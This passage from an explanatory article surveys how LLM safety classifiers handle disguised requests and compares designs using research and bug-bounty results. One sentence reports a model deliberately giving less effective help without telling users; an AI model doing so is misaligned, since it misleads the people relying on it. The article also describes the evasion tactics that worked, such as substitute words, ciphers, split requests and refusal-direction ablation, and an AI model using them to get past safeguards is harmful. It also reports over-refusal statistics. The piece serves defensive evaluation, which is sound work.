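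The classifier made many mistakes on the original prompts too, so a changed decision isn't necessarily wrong. The F1 scores are more informative. The alterations lowered the average from 0.496 to 0.405, and correcting the text raised it to 0.473, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

The researchers made the alterations themselves, though, and wrote the correction steps to reverse them. They also used three of the six alterations in training. Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop" and say it doesn't cover someone who adapts to the defence. The test is reasonable evidence that correction works on alterations the developers expect.

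The test also cannot measure whether correction causes false alarms, because all 520 prompts were harmful. False alarms are a concern with this classifier, which flagged between 11% and 86% of the harmless texts in four other Polish collections. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which concerns medical texts, describes a better test. It compares a classifier's results on clean text, damaged text, corrected text, and clean text that has been run through the corrector. The last condition shows whether correction spoils text that had no errors.

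### Training a guard on altered text

Developers can train the classifier on misspelled text instead of correcting the text first. They alter copies of labelled examples, keep the original labels, and train on both the originals and the altered copies. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites 2018 work by Heigold and others, who found that noisy text made the language software of the time perform much worse and that training on such text reduced the damage.

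The developers have to alter harmless examples as well as harmful ones. If the pizzeria misspelled only the pineapple requests in its training data, the guard could learn to treat bad spelling itself as a warning sign. It would then flag a request for a "mushrom" pizza.

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, trained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters for Russian and English. They applied eight kinds of alteration to both harmful and harmless text, and these altered copies made up 38,729 of the 464,092 training texts. Where possible, they also paired each harmful example with a harmless one on a related subject, such as illegal drugs with pharmacology.

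One alteration imitates the common mistake of typing Russian while the keyboard is set to English. An early version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests written this way, even though its training data included the same kind of alteration. The researchers found that their training and test software converted six letters differently. After they fixed this and changed the mix of altered examples, the released guard missed 12.5%.

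The two versions differed in more than the conversion, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. An intermediate version missed 6.1% of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged 35.8% of the harmless ones. The new mix of examples lowered false alarms to 26.2% but raised misses to 12.5%, so the final miss rate partly reflects a trade-off between the two errors.

A test from earlier in development better isolates the effect of the training examples. When the researchers removed all keyboard-layout examples from the training data, the guard's miss rate on this alteration rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. The guard had evidently learned particular alterations rather than how to handle unfamiliar spelling in general, and even small differences between training and use may have mattered.

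In the main test, the guard wrongly flagged 5.3% of 450 harmless requests in their original form and 13.9% across all their altered versions, so the alterations made false alarms about 2.6 times as common. Misses, or harmful requests the guard failed to flag, rose from 4.1% to 12.3%. The guard flagged only 1.6% of the full set of 4,234 clean harmless requests. Using that figure as the baseline exaggerates the effect of the alterations, because the 450 requests the researchers altered were harder to classify.

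Oblakov and colleagues then trained the released guard for six more rounds to improve it, but reducing either false alarms or misses on altered text repeatedly increased the other. One round cut false alarms on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts from 61% to 20%, but misses on altered harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the team rejected the new version. An operator whose users rarely disguise their requests might well have preferred it.

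The guard's small size may be part of the problem. In the researchers' comparison, Alibaba's larger Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B wrongly flagged about 5% of altered harmless requests and missed 15% of harmful ones, while their own guard wrongly flagged 13% and missed 13%. The larger guard also took 153 milliseconds per message, compared with 14 for the small one. But size alone isn't enough, since a 32-billion-parameter model that the team considered as a teacher for the guard flagged 83% of the harmless keyboard-layout texts in one sample, compared with 25% for the small guard.

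The released guard's highest miss rate, 31%, was on requests that the researchers had rewritten in informal language, a kind of rewriting they hadn't used in training. A spelling corrector wouldn't have helped much either, because this rewriting changes the words as well as their spelling. All these Russian results are probably somewhat too favorable, because the team wrote the test set and used it during development.

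According to The Hacker News, HiddenLayer also recommends training on altered examples and choosing a guard with a Unigram tokenizer. A Unigram tokenizer finds the most probable way to split a whole word instead of merging letters in a fixed order, and HiddenLayer's method didn't work against it. Changing the tokenizer usually means changing the whole guard model, so this is easiest to do before buying one.

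### Counting characters per token

A filter can also flag disguised text without working out what it means. The filter in *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) relies on the way tokenizers split unfamiliar strings into short pieces. It flags messages that average too few characters per token. The system has to split the message into tokens anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

The sentence "My aunt wants a pineapple pizza for lunch." has 42 characters, including the spaces and the full stop. If the tokenizer splits "pineapple" in two and uses one token for each of the other words and one for the full stop, the sentence takes ten tokens, or 4.2 characters per token. The researchers set the threshold at 2.92 for the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the filter would flag this sentence only if it took 15 tokens or more.

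A cipher can easily have that effect. In the researchers' example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 tokens after a simple letter-substitution cipher (2.1 characters per token).

A single misspelling lowers the score far less. If "pinaepple" takes three tokens, the sentence about the aunt has eleven and scores 3.8, well above the threshold. Replacing "pineapple" with "lantern" gives 40 characters in nine tokens and a score of 4.4, higher than the original. The method is therefore useful against encoded text, but not against the misspelling and word substitution that defeated the pizzeria's keyword rule.

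Zychlinski and Kainan tested it on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways, such as writing it backwards or replacing letters with digits, and used the tokenizers of four models. The best thresholds ranged from 2.69 to 2.92. Accuracy on each type of encoding was between 99.1% and 99.8%. The researchers describe no separate test data, so they seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

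They don't give the false positive rate, but their accuracy figures allow an estimate. Each tokenizer had the same accuracy on four of the five encodings, and the ordinary prompts were the same in every comparison, so nearly all the errors probably came from those prompts. They made up half of each comparison, so the 99.6% accuracy for GPT-4o's tokenizer implies a false positive rate of about 0.8%. For the other tokenizers, the estimate ranges from 0.4% to 1.2%. At 0.8%, the filter would flag 8,000 of every million ordinary messages.

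The rate could be higher in real conversations, because some normal English also has short tokens. "If it is up to me, I am in." has 27 characters and 11 tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token. Its score of 2.5 is below all four thresholds.

Code, serial numbers and unusual surnames could cause similar errors, since tokenizers often split them into short pieces. The researchers don't report separate results for these. A flag also shows at most that a text is encoded, not that it is harmful. For example, the filter could flag a harmless message from a programmer who pastes an encoded file into a chat and asks why it won't open.

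In Chinese and Arabic, the method is much worse at telling ordinary text from disguised text. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using GPT-2's older tokenizer to recognise such scripts first. This tokenizer often splits one Chinese character into several tokens, and decoding those tokens one at a time produces more characters than the original text had. This doesn't happen with English text. The system can then exempt Chinese from the threshold, but this leaves encoded Chinese undetected. The researchers didn't test languages such as Polish or Finnish, which also use the Latin alphabet. Most tokenizers contain fewer whole words from these languages, so ordinary sentences in them may score closer to the threshold.

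If only part of a message is encoded, the average over the whole message may look normal. The researchers therefore propose checking a few tokens at a time. They illustrate this with groups of five but give no error rates. With smaller groups, the filter would catch shorter encoded passages, but a few short words in a row would also be more likely to trigger it.

### Who gets the false alarms

An average false positive rate hides large differences between users, because people write differently. The best evidence for this is the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test, in which Oblakov and colleagues altered the same roughly 450 harmless Russian requests in eight ways.

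| How the harmless request was written | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.3% |
| All in lower case | 3.3% |
| All in capitals | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% |
| Extra symbols inserted | 8.4% |
| Some characters replaced by symbols | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% |
| Informal rewriting | 10.7% |

Several of these are ordinary habits or accidents. Someone living abroad may write Russian in Latin letters because their work computer has no Russian keyboard. In this test, the guard flagged such requests about two and a half times as often as the same requests in Cyrillic. It would flag people who leave caps lock on even more often, and people who never use capitals slightly less often than average.

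These tests didn't include text by dyslexic users or second-language writers. Software altered most of the requests, and people make different mistakes than software does. A dyslexic writer may spell a word by its sound, and a learner may carry over spellings and grammar from another language. The results make it plausible that both groups would trigger more false alarms than other users, but they can't show how many more. A developer would need harmless messages typed by such writers to measure the difference.

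The difference grows if a service suspends people after repeated flags, as China's TC260 recommends after three in a row. Suppose a service used this guard and its errors were independent. If each of a user's harmless requests had a 5.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of three consecutive flags would be about 1 in 6,700. For someone who wrote in capitals, each request would have a 17.3% chance, and the chance of three consecutive flags would be about 1 in 190. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same person tends to make the same mistakes and ask about the same subjects, so the risk for those users may be higher.

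An operator can reduce this problem by treating a flag as a reason to review the request before blocking it. Oblakov and colleagues intend their guard's verdict to be used this way and leave the decision to block to the surrounding application.

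## Classifiers that judge the request and the answer together

To catch a defined substitute such as "lantern", a filter has to connect the word with the sentence that defines it, then decide whether the operator would want to block the result. Anthropic trains guard models to do this from written descriptions of what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a version that checked requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement that reads them together.

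### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic's written rules, which it calls a constitution, list categories of harmful and harmless content in plain language. One constitution for chemical weapons lists obtaining restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless.

A language model without safety training writes requests for every category in these lists, along with answers, so each example comes with a label. Other software translates or paraphrases the examples, or disguises them with known evasion methods, and keeps the labels. A model also invents new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection. The resulting filter doesn't compare messages with the lists.

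The pizzeria's constitution might list "how to make a pineapple pizza" as harmful and "whether a dish contains pineapple" as harmless. The word "pineapple" would then appear under both labels, so a classifier couldn't do well by reacting to it alone. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless categories essential for limiting over-refusal. To ban durian as well, the owner would only need to add a line to the constitution to generate new examples.

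The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's prompt and was trained to block attempts to set up a code, such as "let Q mean pineapple". This presumably risks false positives, since people also define symbols in algebra homework and computer programs. The output classifier read only the answer. After each token, it estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold.

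### Testing the first system

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions. The researchers invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, to attack a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

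None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One seemed to, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. The most successful participants mostly reworded questions to sound harmless, or obtained very long answers that happened to score points on the grading scheme. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

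The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which was far too strict for ordinary use. Its success against attackers is therefore weak evidence of how well a system that people would tolerate would work. Sharma and colleagues built a second version with smaller classifiers, more harmless categories and new thresholds. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated attacks of kinds left out of its training, keeping only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. Claude's trained refusals alone stopped 14% of these attacks, and adding the classifiers raised this to more than 95%.

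In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the second version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. No human attackers specifically targeted this version, and the prototype had a 44% refusal rate, so neither version was shown to both resist human attackers and keep refusals low.

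### Reading the answer beside the request

Further attacks exposed two weaknesses in the separate classifiers. Some users spread a request through a longer text, and the input classifier didn't recognise the pieces. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request, sometimes by replacing sensitive words with harmless ones, as with the defined substitute. "Scatter the lantern over the ham" looks like a mistake on its own, but a filter that also processes the customer's first message, which defines "lantern", can identify the topping.

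Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then checks the answer in batches, together with the request. It needed no special training, because the classifier trained on inputs already worked well for this task.

Disguises also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two is a reason for caution, since someone may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. Replacing a single word presumably reduces it very little.

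The researchers paid people to attack four successive systems. In the table, an attack method is high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk methods found | Attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
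| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers found high-risk methods about half as often per attempt against the exchange classifier as against the separate classifiers. But the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. For the last system, that chance is about 15%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments partway through.

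Attackers also needed more time against the exchange classifier. Against the separate classifiers, they found four methods that got all eight questions answered, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Against the exchange classifier they found one, which took 100 hours. These results, and the fact that the exchange classifier sees the definitions of substituted words, make it likely that the newer design is better, though by how much is uncertain.

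### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the pair it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller one in front of it. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the large one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some computing time, so the operator can make that stage very sensitive.

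Suppose the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3, roughly the ratio in the study. Running the large one on 100 exchanges takes 300 units. Running the small one on all 100 and the large one on the 10 most suspicious takes 100 + 30 = 130 units, 77% of which the small classifier uses. The actual system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a newer large classifier that needs less compute.

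The first stage still used most of the compute, so the researchers replaced its small classifier with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run. When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they did better than two classifiers.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. If the probe had decided alone at the same threshold, it would have blocked about 110 times as many requests.

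Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the new design doesn't account for most of that drop. In their comparison, the old design with updated thresholds refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. All of these figures presumably include some correct refusals.

As in the staged system of Kramár and colleagues, an exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. But in about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. The version with two classifiers had passed the same test, but experts working outside the payment programme later broke it with universal methods, using automated tools and considerable effort.

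### Flagged requests in the 2026 Claude models

The Claude Fable series, Anthropic's strongest public models in 2026, uses classifiers of this kind, but a flagged request usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works. Requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8. Requests in sensitive areas of biology, and a narrow set about building advanced AI models, go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Neither the Fable model nor a weaker one answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

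A false positive does much less harm to the user when the flagged request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused. Someone with a harmless question about a virus still gets a competent reply, so Anthropic can flag more requests than it could if every flag meant a refusal. The method depends on the weaker model being unable to give the dangerous help, or refusing to. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have their own safeguards, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a narrow set of requests to them is also blocked or sent to a still weaker model.

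The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web pages and its memory of earlier conversations. This helps them catch a definition hidden in a document, but it also means that text the user never wrote can trigger a switch, much as a hidden "David Mayer" could stop ChatGPT. When certain classifiers, including the one for biology, block a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, to make repeated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. As a result, some people pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

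Complaints began as soon as Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Silicon Canals reported that users who asked basic biology questions were being sent to the weaker model, and quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Independent testers had trouble measuring the model's performance. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the weaker model took over on every task in the ProgramBench benchmark.

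At first, Fable 5 treated requests about developing advanced AI models differently, deliberately giving less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these interventions visible, as Willison recorded on his blog. Without a visible block, a user may act on the worse answer instead of rephrasing the question or going elsewhere.

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that could serve either attack or defence, and benign uses. Its classifiers aim to block prohibited and high-risk requests, but they also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin". After suspending Fable 5 in June, Anthropic brought it back in July with a new classifier, which it acknowledged flagged harmless coding and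 debugging more often.

The biology classifier, by contrast, became less restrictive. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The change helped most with everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, while virology, toxicology and drug design remained restricted. It would have been hard to make this change with a word list, because patients and researchers use many of the same words.

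Fable 5.1 was released in September. According to Anthropic, it produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

Over 1,000 hours of paid attacks before Fable 5's launch produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

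### Training the model to judge its answer

Separate classifiers leave the main model's behaviour unchanged. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a way of training the model itself, which it calls safe completions. This training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules and penalises unsafe content in the answer, whatever the request looked like, rather than teaching the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse.

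The difference matters most for dual-use questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses. If a customer asks the pizzeria's assistant how restaurants cook with pineapple, a model that sorts requests can only accept or decline. A model trained on safe completions could explain that heat makes the fruit sweeter and leave out the recipe. OpenAI reported gains in both safety and helpfulness, especially on dual-use questions.

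When the reward depends on the answer, a trigger word in the request should matter less. Disguising the request should also help less, because a dangerous answer is dangerous however the user asked for it. But if the user also has the model write a substitute word such as "lantern" in its answer, the model still has to recognise what that answer means.

### Several independent grounds for refusal

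Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to make refusal itself harder to disable. In engineering, a lock fails closed if it stays locked when the power goes out, and fails open if it unlocks. Refusal in current models fails open because removing a single direction from the activations can disable it, as Arditi and colleagues had shown. Coalson and Hong found that six different attacks all weakened the model's activity along such a direction.

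Their method trains the model in rounds. The researchers find a direction that controls refusal, block it, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without it. Then they find the direction the model now relies on, block both, and train again. After ten rounds, the model should have several independent mechanisms for refusal. They also train it on harmless requests, which keeps its other behaviour close to the original.

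In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to only 1%. In a version that blocked only the latest direction in each round, the share rose to 97% in the same test. That version had also learned several directions, but they evidently weren't independent. The first model's later directions were almost inactive on ordinary harmful requests, so something the researchers haven't identified probably also supported refusal.

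Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the average success rate of the six attacks fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The best of four competing methods reduced it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two results was not quite statistically significant. But one attack, which disguises the form of the text, still succeeded 21.5% of the time on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, where three of the competing methods held it to 6% or less.

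Over-refusal increased more than the overall average suggests. Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, but this figure combines everyday instructions with requests that merely sound harmful. On 50 safe prompts from XSTest, the share answered fell from about 92% before training to 80% after it. That was still higher than the best competing method's 61%, but Coalson and Hong had trained their models on XSTest's other 200 safe prompts, which probably helped.

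Having more grounds for refusal might also make a model less dependent on any one trigger word, but the study didn't test this. All the directions could respond to the same words.

### Which stage fails most?

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tried to find out which layer of a chatbot's safeguards an operator with a limited budget should improve first. They treated the safeguards as four consecutive checkpoints. The first two check the words of the request and then its intent, and the last two do the same for the answer.

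They rewrote 81 harmful requests in up to thirteen ways, each meant to get past one checkpoint, and sent them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 3,312 tests in all. A language model graded each answer from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The table shows the average grade as a percentage of the maximum.

| Checkpoint the wording was meant to get past | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
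|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Words of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Intent of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Words of the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Intent of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Replacing letters with similar symbols lowered these models' scores to 7%, 5% and 15%, below those of the direct requests, and some replies showed that the model had noticed the disguise. Replacing the harmful terms with milder words roughly doubled the scores of GPT-5 and Claude and raised Gemini's to 34%. So a misspelling that gets past a keyword rule may make a trained refusal more likely, while milder wording can make it less likely.

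Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that checks on the answer are the weakest, but their results don't establish this, because the prompts aimed at the answer also disguised the intent of the request. Prompts aimed at the words of the answer added 6 points for Claude and Gemini, but 25 for GPT-5, compared with prompts that disguised only the intent. Disguising the intent alone produced more than half of the total rise over direct requests in all three models.

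The researchers call the sequence of checkpoints a useful abstraction and concede that safety training influences a model at every stage. Separate input and output filters do run in order, but the tests used only the models' ordinary interfaces, which don't show whether a refusal came from a filter or the model, or whether the model has a separate check on its answer. The table is therefore better evidence about which kinds of wording work than about which component failed.

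The grading makes the later rows harder to interpret. The grader was given the category of harm but not the original request, so it couldn't check whether an answer would have helped with it. Partial answers also earned partial marks. When prompts disguised their intent, GPT-5 complied fully only 7% of the time, and nearly all of its 62% came from partial answers. Some of these may have been the safe completions OpenAI intended, which give general information but leave out the dangerous details.

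Someone who controls the system can locate failures more directly by removing one layer at a time. Sharma and colleagues did this with a tenth of the prompts from their 2025 attack programme. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions. On these prompts, safety training made the smallest proportional difference and the input classifier made the largest.
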